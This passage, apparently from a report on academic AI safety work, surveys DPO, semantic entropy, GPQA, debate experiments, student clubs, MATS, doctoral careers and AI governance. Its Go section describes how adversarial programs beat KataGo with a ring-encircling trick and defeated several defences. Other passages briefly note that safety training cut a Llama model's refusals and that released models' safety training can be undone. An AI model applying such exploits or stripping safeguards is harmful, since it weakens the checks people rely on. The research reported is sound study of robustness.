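Until 2023, training a chatbot on human preferences generally took two stages. Developers first trained a separate reward model to predict which of two answers people would prefer. They then used reinforcement learning to raise the chatbot's scores from the reward model, with a penalty for moving too far from the original chatbot. The second stage took a lot of computing power and was often unstable.

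In *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), Rafael Rafailov, Archit Sharma, Eric Mitchell and three Stanford professors showed how to skip the reward model. They started from a known formula for the best possible chatbot under a given reward and penalty. Rearranged, the formula gives the reward of an answer *y* in terms of the chatbot itself:

reward(*y*) = β log(π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)) + a constant for the prompt

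Here π(*y*) is the probability that the new chatbot gives the answer *y*, π₀(*y*) is the probability that the original one does, and β sets the size of the penalty. The chatbot therefore contains its own reward model, in which an answer has a high reward if the new chatbot is much more likely to give it than the original was.

The standard model of human choices says that the chance of someone preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. When you subtract one reward from the other, the constant, which nobody could calculate in practice, disappears. The training loss is then

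−log *s*(β[log(π(good)/π₀(good)) − log(π(bad)/π₀(bad))])

where *s* is the logistic function, *s*(*z*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any number into a probability. At the start of training both ratios are 1, so the predicted chance that people prefer the good answer is 50% and the loss is 0.69. Suppose β is 0.5, and training doubles the probability of the good answer and halves that of the bad one. The predicted chance rises to 67% and the loss falls to 0.41.

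In a test on summarising Reddit posts, GPT-4 rated summaries from direct preference optimization (DPO) better than human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for summaries from reinforcement learning (PPO). People preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. The models had at most about 6 billion parameters. Xu and colleagues at Tsinghua University later reported, in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024), that carefully tuned PPO did better than DPO, especially on programming.

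The loss depends only on how the probabilities of the two answers change relative to each other, so halving the probability of the good answer and cutting that of the bad one to an eighth of its original value also gives a loss of 0.41. Both answers are then less likely, so the chatbot must be saying something else more often. Noam Razin and colleagues at Princeton found in 2024 that, as a result, training meant to make a model safer could make it less safe. They trained a Llama 3 model to prefer some refusals over others, and its refusal rate on unsafe requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4%.

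### Oxford's test for invented answers

Sebastian Farquhar, Jannik Kossen, Lorenz Kuhn and Yarin Gal published *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* in *Nature* in 2024. They ask a model the same question several times and check whether the answers mean the same thing. For example, ten answers about the capital of Australia might include seven that mean Canberra, two that mean Sydney and one that means Melbourne.

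A second language model does the grouping. It puts two answers together if each implies the other, so "Canberra" and "It's Canberra, not Sydney" count as the same. Semantic entropy is then the usual measure of spread, applied to the groups:

−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.80 nats

Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. It would be 0 if all ten answers meant the same thing and 2.30 if they all meant different things. Without the grouping step, ten differently worded answers would score 2.30 even if they all meant Canberra.

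Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and question sets. Their main measure was how often a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen right one. Random scores would give 50%. Semantic entropy averaged 79%, compared with about 69% for the same calculation without grouping and 70% for asking the model whether its answer was true. That is a clear improvement, but a hospital using it would still miss many wrong answers or flag many right ones.

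Semantic entropy can detect only errors that vary between answers to the same question. If a model learned from a bad source that Australia's capital is Sydney and says so ten times, the score is 0. Farquhar and colleagues stated this limit, but people who describe the method as a hallucination detector often leave it out. The method also takes about ten times as much computation per answer. Kossen, Gal and others at Oxford later trained a simple probe to estimate semantic entropy from a model's internal activity during a single answer. The probe takes much less computation, but it doesn't work for users of a closed model, who can't see that activity.

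### Hard questions and debates at NYU

Sandwiching experiments on scalable oversight need questions that experts can answer and the people using the AI can't. In 2023 David Rein, Sam Bowman and colleagues, mostly at NYU, released GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People who had a doctorate in the relevant field, or were studying for one, wrote the questions, and two others with similar training tried to answer each one. Skilled people from other fields then tried, with unlimited use of the web but no AI assistants.

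On GPQA, experts got 65% of the questions right, or 74% excluding mistakes they clearly recognised afterwards. Non-experts got 34%, despite spending more than half an hour on each question on average. Guessing would give 25%, and the best GPT-4 system got 39%. At the time, the gap between experts and non-experts made GPQA a good test for oversight.

Models then improved quickly. OpenAI reported in September 2024 that its o1 model had beaten human experts on the hardest 198 questions, and Google reported in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro had scored 91.9% on them. A score that high leaves little room to tell newer models apart, particularly as some of the remaining errors may be due to flawed questions. It also does not show that a model can do a doctoral student's job, since each question has four possible answers and takes minutes or hours rather than months.

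In an early debate experiment by the NYU group, Alicia Parrish and colleagues (2022) gave people short arguments for competing answers to hard reading questions, and the arguments didn't help. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Julian Michael and colleagues tried longer debates. Two people who had read a story argued for different answers in front of a judge who could see only the passages they quoted. For comparison, other judges talked to a single "consultant" who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

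Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after talking to a consultant, and the debates were about a third shorter. The comparison is fair for a future in which people rely on a single AI system that may be misleading them, but it also favors debate, since half of the consultants were arguing for something false. With AI debaters, the group found little difference between debate and consultancy, perhaps because the models of the time argued badly.

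The London study described earlier, in which debate raised human judges' accuracy to 88%, used stronger AI debaters and the same kind of reading task. In 2024 Google DeepMind researchers tried debate on a wider range of tasks with weaker AI models as judges. Debate beat consultancy throughout, but where the judge already had all the information, it wasn't consistently better than letting the judge answer alone. This suggests that debate works well for giving judges facts they lack, but there is much less evidence that it helps judges who can't follow the reasoning.

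### Beating Go programs that beat everyone

Go programs have been far better than any human since about 2017. In 2022 Tony Wang of MIT, Adam Gleave and colleagues, including Russell at Berkeley, trained a program to find and exploit weaknesses in KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The program played repeatedly against a fixed version of KataGo and used KataGo's own network to predict its replies. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman strength by drawing KataGo into serious blunders, though it was not a strong player in general.

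The main trick is simple enough for people to learn. The attacker lets KataGo form a ring around a group of stones, then surrounds the ring. KataGo appears not to detect the danger until it is too late. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and a member of the team, used this trick to beat a top program in 14 of 15 games without a computer's help. It also worked against several other programs.

Go programs stayed vulnerable under three different defences, although they ought to be fairly easy to defend because the rules never change and a program can practise against itself indefinitely. KataGo's developers added examples of a known attack to its training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng, Gleave and colleagues trained new attackers, and one beat the improved KataGo in 91% of games. They then had attacker and defender take turns to improve, and a new attacker still won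 81% of games. A defender that used a transformer, the kind of network behind chatbots, instead of the usual image-style network lost 78% of its games.

Not all AI systems are necessarily this fragile. These attackers could play as many games as they liked against a copy of the program, while a company can limit how often strangers test its chatbot. But security defences often stop every known attack and then fail against the next one, and the Go results show that superhuman ability doesn't prevent this.

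This result is also the hardest to attribute. Gleave was still a doctoral student at Berkeley when the project began, so Berkeley can reasonably claim some credit for the original attack. His nonprofit, FAR.AI, led the later defence study and deserves most of the credit for the evidence about defences.

### Which results changed practice

The Stanford method has had the clearest effect on what companies do. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the company tried reinforcement learning for its largest models but chose direct preference optimisation because it needed less computing power and worked better, especially at following instructions. Meta also added a term to the loss that keeps the preferred answers likely, which addresses the flaw the Princeton group studied. Developers have since returned to reinforcement learning for tasks such as mathematics and programming,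 where software can check the answers.

The method spread quickly because it replaced an expensive step that companies already used, and a student could try it in an afternoon. Google researchers published a similar shortcut the same month, so companies would probably have had something like it fairly soon. Stanford's version was simpler, and it was public. It may have mattered most to other universities, which could now run preference training on a few chips.

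AI companies began to report GPQA scores as a measure of scientific ability when they released new models. Far fewer people have used the questions for their original purpose, which was to study how non-experts can supervise a more knowledgeable system.

Smoothing and semantic entropy have mostly influenced other researchers, who build on them or try to beat them. A company has little reason to run a classifier 100,000 times or generate ten answers to every question unless a customer or regulator asks for that level of assurance. The Go attack led KataGo's developers to change its training, but otherwise it has mainly given security researchers a memorable argument. Academics have also shown that people can undo the safety training of released models, which anyone deciding whether to publish a model's weights now has to consider.

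Of the older results, the off-switch game has had the least effect on products, although it may be the most important. Companies mostly train chatbots on human ratings, and closing the window stops a chatbot without requiring it to defer to anyone. The theory would matter much more for agents that run for weeks and could copy themselves or change their own permissions. Companies would then need a version that still works when the agent's beliefs are wrong, which ten years of follow-up work hasn't produced.

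## Recruiting and training students

Several of the results above began as doctoral work. Dylan Hadfield-Menell was a student when he wrote the off-switch paper, and so was Adam Gleave when he started attacking Go programs. Students who want to do similar work today often first learn about the subject in a student club, a year or two before any professor knows them.

### Clubs and reading groups

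Most student-run AI safety groups offer a reading programme that lasts about a term. Organisers tend to call it a fellowship, though it is usually unpaid. Around ten people meet weekly for an hour or two, and an older student leads the discussion. Technical programmes typically begin with how companies train language models and why a trained system might pursue the wrong goal, then cover scalable oversight, interpretability and robustness. In the week on wrong goals, members might read the Cambridge paper about the agent that ran past its coin and debate whether a chatbot could make the same kind of mistake. Policy programmes focus more on laws, chip exports and international agreements.

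The Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative, in Atlanta, has published unusually frank figures. Its organisers, Khire, yix and colleagues, in *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026*, give these numbers for the year's reading programmes:

| Programme | Applied | Accepted | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical, autumn | 150 | About 58 | 39% |
| Technical, spring | 88 | 68 | 77% |
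| Policy, autumn | 94 | About 22 | 23% |
| Policy, spring | 27 | 21 | 78% |

The technical groups shrank by about half before the end of term, and the policy groups by 15%. About 100 of the 169 people accepted would have finished if all of them had turned up at the start. Some of those who remained no longer did the reading, so the organisers may lengthen the meetings and have people read there. They also suggest starting a technical group with 10 to 12 people to end with five or six.

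More than 15 members went on to paid fellowships or full-time jobs that year, at places including MATS, Meta's alignment team and the Georgia House of Representatives. Some of those fellowships last only three months, so the total doesn't show how many members started long-term careers.

The organisers credit much of their success to conversations. The group's leaders hold about four one-to-one meetings with newcomers each week. One leader took Parv Mahajan to dinner and soon recruited him as an organiser. Mahajan is now chief of staff at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do.

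Some of the Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative's efforts went badly. About 40 people joined groups that worked through a demanding technical curriculum with mentors available on request, and only two still work with the initiative. The organisers concluded that a hard curriculum needs close contact, and replaced the groups with workshops of two or three hours. They also mentored six research projects, and expect two to produce something publishable.

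They also blame a shortage of professors who work on safety. Georgia Tech awarded 155 doctorates in AI-related software fields in 2024, more than any other American university, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), so it has plenty of people who could supervise safety research if they wanted to. Of the roughly eight professors the student organisers have met, at least six have agreed verbally to contribute to a research centre, and the dean of computing has given the go-ahead. A verbal agreement commits a professor to little, but few new centres start with even that much support from several faculty members.

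### Who pays the organisers

Until 2025, Open Philanthropy funded many of these groups directly. That July it handed the job to Kairos, a young nonprofit, as described in Kairos' *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship*. Pathfinder gives each new group $500 at first, then more money based on a budget the organisers write with a mentor. The funding covers computing, speakers and pizza, and some graduate students can also get a stipend for their time. Groups that aren't legal entities spend the money through a card with a spending limit from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, so students don't have to explain the grant to the tax authorities.

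The scheme has grown from 15 organisers a term to more than 100, according to Kairos (2026). Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given Kairos $50 million for two years to expand all its programmes. That is nearly three times the total of the foundation's two main grants to CHAI, which together covered ten years.

### Would they have come anyway?

A group can count the members who found safety jobs, but it is very hard to tell how many would have found one without the group. Suppose 20 members already planned to work on safety and ten of them now do, while 80 joined out of curiosity and two of them now do. The group can report 12 successes, but it may have changed the career direction of only two people and helped the other ten start sooner.

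The Georgia Tech figures seem to have this problem. Almost everyone in the Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative who has completed a competitive fellowship, or seems likely to stay in the field, was interested in AI safety early on. In comments on its earlier review, *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building*, the group estimated that fewer than 5% of new undergraduates who wanted to do research with it had no previous exposure to technical research. The organisers take this as a reason to concentrate on a few exceptional people. That may be the best use of their time, but it makes their results harder to interpret, since exceptional people tend to do well wherever they go.

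No student group appears to have had an independent evaluation of its recruiting and training. The closest is Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, which covers a programme where newcomers spend a few weeks on a project with a mentor. Arb tracked participants and estimated that 5–10% plausibly became safety researchers. The camp's organisers commissioned the work, so the estimate calls for some caution, but it is modest enough to be believable.

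Kairos has traced about 80 people from its programmes to full-time jobs at what it considers core safety organisations. An AI agent searched for former participants, and staff checked each result by hand. Kairos doesn't say how many people took part, so the placement rate can't be calculated. It thinks its programmes were the main cause in a large share of the cases, partly because many of the 80 had no contact with other training programmes. Those people may still have found the jobs through their own determination.

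A lottery would give much better evidence of whether a programme helps its participants. An organiser could accept the clearly strong applicants, draw lots among the borderline ones, and compare the winners and losers three years later. A single club is too small for this, because reliably telling a 10% success rate from a 5% one takes about 430 people in each group. SPAR, a research mentoring programme that Kairos also runs, had 6,000 applicants in its latest round and expected to take well over 500. It could run the test in one round, though it would have to turn down some people whom its staff slightly preferred.

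### Recruiting into one worldview

Critics say that these groups teach one set of beliefs about AI along with the subject. They argue that a first-year student who comes for the free food is taught that superhuman AI is close and could kill everyone, reads mostly writers who agree, and meets an employer who shares these beliefs.

There is some evidence that student programmes in AI safety select for or encourage concern about AI risk. The Virginia AI Security Initiative, at the University of Virginia, says on its website that advanced AI could arrive sooner than expected and bring existential risks. In support of the claim about timing, it links to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives within a few years. At Georgia Tech, the organisers are changing the curriculum to spend more time on the reasons for working on AI safety and less on technical papers. Kairos writes approvingly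 that many more applicants now "just 'get it'" about the risk of losing control of AI, and its count of 80 people excludes anyone whose employer it doesn't consider mission-aligned. Researchers who go on to run experiments on scheming may have picked up the expectation of finding it in these programmes. Christopher Summerfield and his colleagues worried about a close-knit group of this kind.

The organisers can fairly reply that the groups state their views on the front page, membership is voluntary, and a student can leave after one meeting, as many do. Environmental societies recruit people who think climate change is serious, and few object. The groups also differ from one another. A Carnegie Mellon student who blogs as edwardf8 wrote that his campus group had little discussion of AI's short-term threats, and that a retreat was the first time he had talked to people who were really part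 of the AI safety community. He came home still holding different views. The Georgia Tech placements include AI labs and the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, so the members don't all end up in one political camp.

The reply has some merit, but a group can be open about its conclusion without teaching the argument against it. Readers can check for this in a group's reading lists, which Georgia Tech's group publishes and others could. Students who spent a term reading no serious author who thinks the danger is remote or exaggerated would be badly prepared for the first sceptical professor they meet, which is a practical reason to include one.

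### Courses

Courses reach students who would never join a club, and instructors grade their work. The Stanford courses described earlier include some that suit students outside computing, such as Nina Vasan's winter course on AI and mental health and Carlos Guestrin's spring course on the ethics of AI. A student who took the introductory course and the spring seminar in the same year would know by the end whether she wanted to do research. The Stanford Center for AI Safety also presents its courses to companies as a source of trained people, many of them available to recruit.

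Most universities have far fewer than 13 courses. *Reflections on building an AI policy student group*, about George Washington University, describes how much a few interested professors can do when the administration leaves decisions to each of them. Jeffrey Ding teaches AI and great-power relations, Daniel Egel-Weiss teaches the law and policy of biometrics, and Shi Feng, a computer scientist, runs a safety lab for graduate students. Their courses fill up early in registration.

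A reading group can switch to a paper published the day before, while a new course may need a committee's approval a year ahead. But a course is better at making students do the difficult parts, such as proving a bound or getting an experiment to run. It also continues after whoever started it graduates, whereas many clubs depend on people who will be gone in two years. In spring 2026, according to Georgia Tech, one co-director of the Georgia Tech group was a second-year student.

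### MATS and other training programmes

Students who want supervised research and can't find it on campus often apply to nonprofits. The best known is MATS, which takes about 120 people at a time and matches them with researchers from frontier labs, nonprofits and universities. Its mentors include He He of NYU and Shi Feng. The winter 2027 programme runs for 12 weeks in Berkeley and London. MATS pays $6,400 a month, covers housing, meals and travel, and gives technical fellows up to $16,000 a month for computing. More than 80% of fellows who apply for an extension get one, which adds 6 to 12 months at higher pay.

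About 2,200 people applied to MATS for summer 2026, and roughly one in 18 got in. MATS used a language model to remove applicants who were clearly too weak and then to mark the rest against a rubric. For experimental work, research skill counted for 50% of the mark, technical skill for 35% and softer skills for 15%. Around 600 applicants reached the last stage, in which mentors themselves ranked the applicants.

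The formula reduced the research mark to 60% of its value if an applicant's experience was far from the project. For example, a physicist with 8 out of 10 for research and 7 for everything else would score 5.9 instead of 7.5. An applicant with directly relevant experience, 5 for research and the same other marks would score 6.0 and rank above her. The reduction makes sense for a programme that wants people who can start quickly, but a physics student who hopes to change field would benefit from finishing one small safety project before applying.

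MATS has reported for years that most of its alumni stay in the field. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024) found that 78% of 72 survey respondents were doing alignment research. The response rate was only 46%, so the true share could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the others were doing such work, to 90%, if all of them were. In 2026 MATS put the share working in safety or security at about 80%, and its website later gave 75% for everyone who took part before 2026.

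A 2025 survey asked MATS alumni how the programme had helped them. From a list of benefits, 32 people chose better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a mentor's reference. Much of the value therefore comes from becoming known to employers, which matters to a student choosing between MATS and a summer in a professor's lab. MATS analysts treat such answers as an upper limit on the programme's effect because satisfied alumni are more likely to reply. The programme can also help work that some in the field want to slow down. In the earlier survey, three alumni said they worked on making AI more capable, two of them on training Anthropic's models, according to MATS.

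Several other bodies offer something similar:

- SPAR is the largest and easiest to fit around a degree, since its participants work part-time. Applications rose from 2,400 to 6,000 in six months in 2026.
- The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, a nonprofit close to Harvard and MIT, supports student groups at both and has run funded research fellowships of its own.
- GovAI, a nonprofit that studies how to govern AI, had 74 people on its three-month fellowships in 2025. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* mentions alumni at Google DeepMind, the US Senate and Britain's AI Security Institute.
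- OpenAI runs its own *Safety Fellowship*, whose first round lasts from September 2026 to February 2027. The *Safety Fellowship* gives outsiders a stipend, computing and a mentor from the company, so an applicant who plans to criticise OpenAI's models should ask who approves publication.

In April 2026 Kairos argued that the field now had a greater shortage of people who can run things than of researchers. MATS says it has since added a track for founders and field-builders, and that fellows in another of its streams work as junior grantmakers at Coefficient Giving, on a team that gave out more than $150 million in 2025. No university offers a degree in this kind of work, and a professor who needs an executive director may find one through MATS sooner than in her own department.

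These programmes can't replace a doctorate, and most don't try to. Ten or twelve weeks is enough for one project that a mentor has already thought through, but rarely enough to learn which projects are worth starting.

### Getting into a doctoral programme

Applications to American doctoral programmes usually go to a department in December. They include a statement of research interests, grades and about three reference letters, and letters from people who have supervised the applicant's research matter most. Professors read the applications in January and February, interview a few candidates, and make offers by March to start in the autumn. Research centres normally have no doctoral places of their own, so CHAI, for example, told people who hoped to work with Emma Pierson to apply to Berkeley and name her in the application. In Britain, students more often write to a possible supervisor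 first, then apply for a place and for funding, sometimes separately.

A professor may take only one or two new students a year, because she has to pay them and read what they write. She looks for evidence that an applicant can finish something, so a first paper helps more than its content alone would. The Georgia Tech organisers think it can also greatly shorten the path to a full-time job. Once an applicant's grades and prizes are good enough, better ones help less than students expect.

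Stanford HAI reports that 55% of the people who earned American doctorates in AI-related software fields in 2024 were not US residents. It expects the number of foreign graduates to fall because the US government has revoked student visas and discouraged applications. A safety lab at an American university could lose a top recruit just before the academic year starts if it has no plan for students who are stuck abroad.

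In a typical lab, a new student joins an older student's project and meets the professor for an hour each week. She first learns to run experiments and, more slowly, to question their results. By her second or third year, she should be leading a paper and choosing some of her own questions. The professor mostly turns down ideas, spots missing control conditions, and makes her rewrite the introduction. In safety research, the professor should also ask what the student would conclude if the model did nothing alarming.

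Good supervision is often shared. Hadfield-Menell had three advisers at Berkeley, Stuart Russell, Anca Dragan and Pieter Abbeel. Olivia Watkins's advisers were Abbeel and Trevor Darrell, a professor outside CHAI's faculty list. Rohin Shah began his doctorate on software that writes programs and joined CHAI only in his fourth year, after he became convinced that safety mattered. Students who are unsure of their subject should prefer a department with several professors they could work for over the most famous department. Students also enter the field from outside computing. Vael Gates's doctorate was in neuroscience, and Thomas Krendl Gilbert's was in machine ethics and epistemology.

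Problems with supervision usually start well before anyone admits them. Warning signs include a professor who cancels several meetings in a row, a third-year student who can't say which paper is hers, and a group where every project is a deliverable on somebody's grant. A student who notices any of these should talk to another professor while she still has time to change groups.

### Whether to do one

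The case against a doctorate has become stronger. A student who expects AI to do most research within three years has little reason to begin a degree that takes five or six. Kairos used to think its most promising participants needed one to three years before they could do useful work in the field, and now thinks they need five to nine months. Some have left university to start sooner, which Kairos calls highly risky.

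Students can also earn more outside a PhD program. The National Science Foundation's graduate stipend of $37,000 a year is about $3,100 a month, less than half of what MATS pays. Kairos has advertised general staff jobs that involve no research at $105,000 to $145,000. Over five years, someone earning $125,000 instead of $37,000 a year would make $440,000 more before tax.

Kairos applies the estimate of five to nine months only to roughly the top tenth of people in SPAR and the top 30% of student organisers. It doesn't cover the other nine-tenths of SPAR participants, many of whom would apply for the same few jobs with less experience. The forecasts might also be wrong. Someone who gives up a doctorate because they expect AI to do all the research soon, and finds in 2032 that it doesn't, has lost more than someone who trains for five years and is overtaken by AI in the fourth, because the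 second person was paid to learn and could have left at any time.

A doctorate is also the usual way to learn research judgement. The small Princeton-led test of AI agents gave weak evidence that judgement will be the last part of research that AI masters. If so, the skills a company teaches a new engineer in six months may lose their value before those a good supervisor teaches. A doctorate leaves a student free to publish, and universities rarely appoint professors without one.

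Some people combine a doctorate with a job in AI safety. Lawrence Chan began work at METR in January 2023 while he was still a doctoral student at Berkeley. Doctoral students in the US can usually take leave, and many can get a master's degree if they don't return. Leaving before a bachelor's degree is much riskier, because many employers and visa rules require one. For someone who has a firm offer from a good safety team and wants to work on current models, the job is probably better. A student who wants to be a professor, or whose research question no company would want answered, is better off with the doctorate, provided she has found a supervisor she trusts.

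### Where CHAI's students went

CHAI's list of alumni includes 15 former doctoral students.

| Where they work | Number | Names |
|---|---|---|
| Universities, as professors | 3 | Jaime Fernández Fisac (Princeton), Dylan Hadfield-Menell (MIT), Dorsa Sadigh (Stanford) |
| Large AI companies | 5 | Michael Dennis and Rohin Shah (Google DeepMind), Sam Toyer and Olivia Watkins (OpenAI), Smitha Milli (Meta) |
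| Safety nonprofits | 5 | Adam Gleave and Vael Gates (FAR.AI), Lawrence Chan (METR), Daniel Filan (MATS), Dan Hendrycks (Center for AI Safety) |
| Other companies | 2 | Thomas Krendl Gilbert (Hortus AI), Thanard Kurutach (Cruise) |

The list is incomplete and partly dated. Nobody on it finished after 2024, though some students have surely left since. It still calls Hadfield-Menell an assistant professor and Filan a current student. Kurutach may well have left Cruise, since General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis at the end of 2024. People who left the field or left without a degree are the most likely to be missing.

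For comparison, 63% of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada went into industry in 2024, 32% into academia and 2% into government, according to Stanford HAI. Those figures cover graduates' first jobs, while CHAI's list gives later ones, with three of 15 people, or 20%, at universities. Five of the 15 began in academia, almost exactly the national share. They are Hadfield-Menell, Sadigh, Gates, Gilbert and Milli, the last three of whom had university postdocs under way or arranged when CHAI wrote their biographies. Gates, Gilbert and Milli have since left academia, while Fisac moved from the self-driving car company Waymo to Princeton.

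The larger difference is that a third of CHAI's graduates work for nonprofits. Few AI graduates from other labs could have joined organisations like these, because several of them didn't exist when the students enrolled. Gleave and Hendrycks founded the nonprofits they run.

Nationally, the number of new AI PhDs entering industry barely changed between 2022 and 2024, from 280 to 288, while the number entering academia rose from 79 to 145. Stanford HAI argues that this contradicts the story of a brain drain from universities. Its summary says that industry's share stayed flat, but by its own figures that share fell from 77% to 65% of those who went into industry, academia or government. The rise in academic jobs probably includes many postdocs, who may leave in a year or two, as CHAI's did. Companies may also have hired fewer beginners than they wanted to in those years, which would push people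 into postdocs even if they preferred industry.

Whether departures are a loss depends on who leaves. When a student goes to a company, the group loses a researcher it has trained for five years, but universities exist to train people. Shah works on DeepMind's technical safety team and Toyer on OpenAI's model safety team, where they can affect products more directly than a Berkeley paper could. Berkeley would have less influence on those companies if Shah's and Toyer's jobs had gone to people who had never thought about assistance games.

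The few who stay matter too, because each can train others. Hadfield-Menell's student Stephen Casper is now a professor at Harvard. Erdem Bıyık, whom Sadigh supervised at Stanford, became a professor at the University of Southern California after a postdoc at Berkeley. So CHAI's three professors already have at least two former students who can supervise doctorates. If three professors each graduated one student a year, they would produce 30 in a decade, twice as many as are on CHAI's list.

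The field loses much more when a professor leaves than when a graduate does, because it also loses the students she would have taught. Company researchers do some of this teaching as mentors at MATS, but they work with their students for weeks instead of years. A university that wants to stay useful to the field should therefore worry less about where its graduates go and more about keeping their supervisors, for instance by hiring a second safety professor before a company makes the only one an offer.

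## Governance research and public advice

Some university groups study the rules for AI and AI's effects on people, and they can do most of this work without a company's permission or many chips. Their influence is hard to check because a centre that says it shaped a law is often the only source for the claim, whereas a lab can publish the code for a defence it says works.

### Oxford and the European code

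The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative has two directors, Robert Trager, who studies international relations, and Michael Osborne, who works on machine learning. It often brings experts together, questions them and writes up what it learns. For *The Role of Investors in AI Governance* (2026), it held six roundtables with 62 institutional investors from 12 countries and conducted 60 interviews. Most of these investors deal with publicly listed companies, so the findings are less useful for OpenAI and Anthropic, which were still private.

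The initiative's clearest link to a rule is the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, the kind of model behind chatbots. The code describes a way for companies that provide these models to meet their legal duties under the EU's AI Act. Thirteen independent experts drafted it, with comments from more than 1,000 interested parties, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Marta Ziosi, a postdoc at the Oxford initiative, was one of the vice-chairs. Signing is voluntary, but it gives companies a simpler way to show that they comply with the Act. The Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta isn't on the list.

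The safety chapter requires companies with the most advanced models to meet the "state of the art", but doesn't specify how to decide what that is. If it just meant whatever the leading companies do, they could lower the standard by all doing less. *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (Eder, Oueslati and colleagues, 2026), a memo from the Oxford initiative, proposes that a practice should be technically feasible now, effective enough to justify its burden, and open to independent checking. For example, a company's test that is easy to run and catches models hiding dangerous abilities would meet the first two conditions, but would fail the third if nobody outside the company could see how it works. The EU's AI Office would decide what qualifies, with support from a panel of scientists.

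There is no public sign yet that the AI Office has adopted this process. Ziosi's part in the code was more direct, though outsiders can't tell which of its provisions came from her. The Oxford Martin School's *Governing AI for the public good* (2026) cites affiliates in senior roles at the AI Office and Britain's AI Security Institute as evidence that the initiative turns research into regulation. Such centres probably do have most of their influence through people in these roles, but this makes the effect of any single paper almost impossible to trace. Some papers also fail to have their intended effect. In December 2024 the initiative published one about a forthcoming British bill on frontier AI, which the government had still not introduced by September 2026.

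### Cambridge and Princeton

Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence helped build a free web tool for companies whose products the AI Act treats as high-risk, such as software that ranks job applicants. *A Toolkit for Compliance, a Toolkit for Justice* (Hollanek, Vignali and colleagues, 2025) describes the process. An Italian AI company approached the centre in late 2022. The two teams met online every week for about a year and a half, held two 2-day design sessions in person, and sent drafts to a board of outside experts. One academic listed every task in the Act. The company's staff built the software and supplied examples from their own work.

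The academics draw on feminist and anti-racist theory, and they wanted the tool to go further than the law, for example by guiding developers to consult the people their system will affect, which the Act doesn't explicitly require. Partway through the project, the global consulting firm Accenture bought the Italian company. The teams kept working together, but a consulting firm stands to gain when companies need help with new rules.

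In this case the law shaped the research, so the research should be judged by its effect on companies. Hollanek and colleagues acknowledge that companies rarely, if ever, use such toolkits. They designed theirs with a company to try to avoid this, but they don't report how many other companies have used it.

Computer scientists and lawyers work on the same questions at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. In a post on the center's blog, Kylie Zhang and Peter Henderson ask whether American states can regulate the risk that AI will reveal nuclear secrets. Under the federal Atomic Energy Act, information about designing nuclear weapons is secret from the moment it exists, whoever produces it. A state that ordered a company to test whether its chatbot could design a warhead might be ordering it to create information that only the federal government can authorise people to hold.

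The centre also holds roundtables for policymakers, briefs Congress and works with the chief AI officers of federal agencies, according to Princeton SPIA's *The Princeton AI Dialogues*. No law can be traced to this work, although private briefings would leave little evidence of any influence they had.

### Toronto and Northwestern

A proposal from the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute, called "regulatory markets", has reached a legislature. Gillian Hadfield, an economist and lawyer who used to direct the institute, developed it with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. The government would set a goal, such as the highest acceptable rate of dangerous advice from a medical chatbot, and license private regulators. These regulators would compete for AI companies' business by finding cheap ways to meet the goal. *How AI regulation can drive Canada's economic future* (Hadfield,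 2025) presents this as a new industry as well as a safety measure.

Letting companies choose between government-licensed regulators is attractive because governments often lack the technical staff to write detailed rules, and the public has no say in rules that companies write for themselves. The main danger is that companies will choose the most lenient regulator. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and many of those securities got top ratings they didn't deserve. A government could withdraw a lax regulator's licence, but identifying one would require some of the technical staff that the scheme was meant to make unnecessary.

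In April 2024 the institute brought together 33 experts to work through the practical steps, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Can a market-based regulatory framework help govern AI?*. The idea then reached California as a bill, SB 813, which would have given companies some protection from lawsuits if they met a private certifier's standards, according to Fathom's *The Cognitive Revolution Podcast*. Fathom promotes the proposal alongside Hadfield. The bill does not appear to have become law.

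Hadfield has since moved to Johns Hopkins University and is now only an affiliate of the institute, according to her CV (Hadfield, 2026). A student who wants to work on regulatory markets should probably apply to Johns Hopkins.

Unlike the other groups, Northwestern's Center for Advancing Safety of Machine Intelligence planned to fund projects at many institutions in its first year and look for industry partners in the next two, Campus Technology reported. Its funder, Underwriters Laboratories, has long experience in product safety, which should give the research an easier route into technical standards than most academics have. So far, no AI standard can be clearly traced to the centre. The funder made its three-year commitment in 2022, so applicants may want to ask what has replaced it.

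### The sociotechnical camp and the alignment camp

Much of this research is sociotechnical, meaning it studies an AI system together with the people and institutions that use it, whereas technical alignment research mostly studies the system itself. For example, an alignment researcher might ask whether a talking toy follows its designer's instructions and refuses dangerous requests. Researchers in the University of Cambridge's education faculty instead studied how such toys affect young children, according to the university's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children*.

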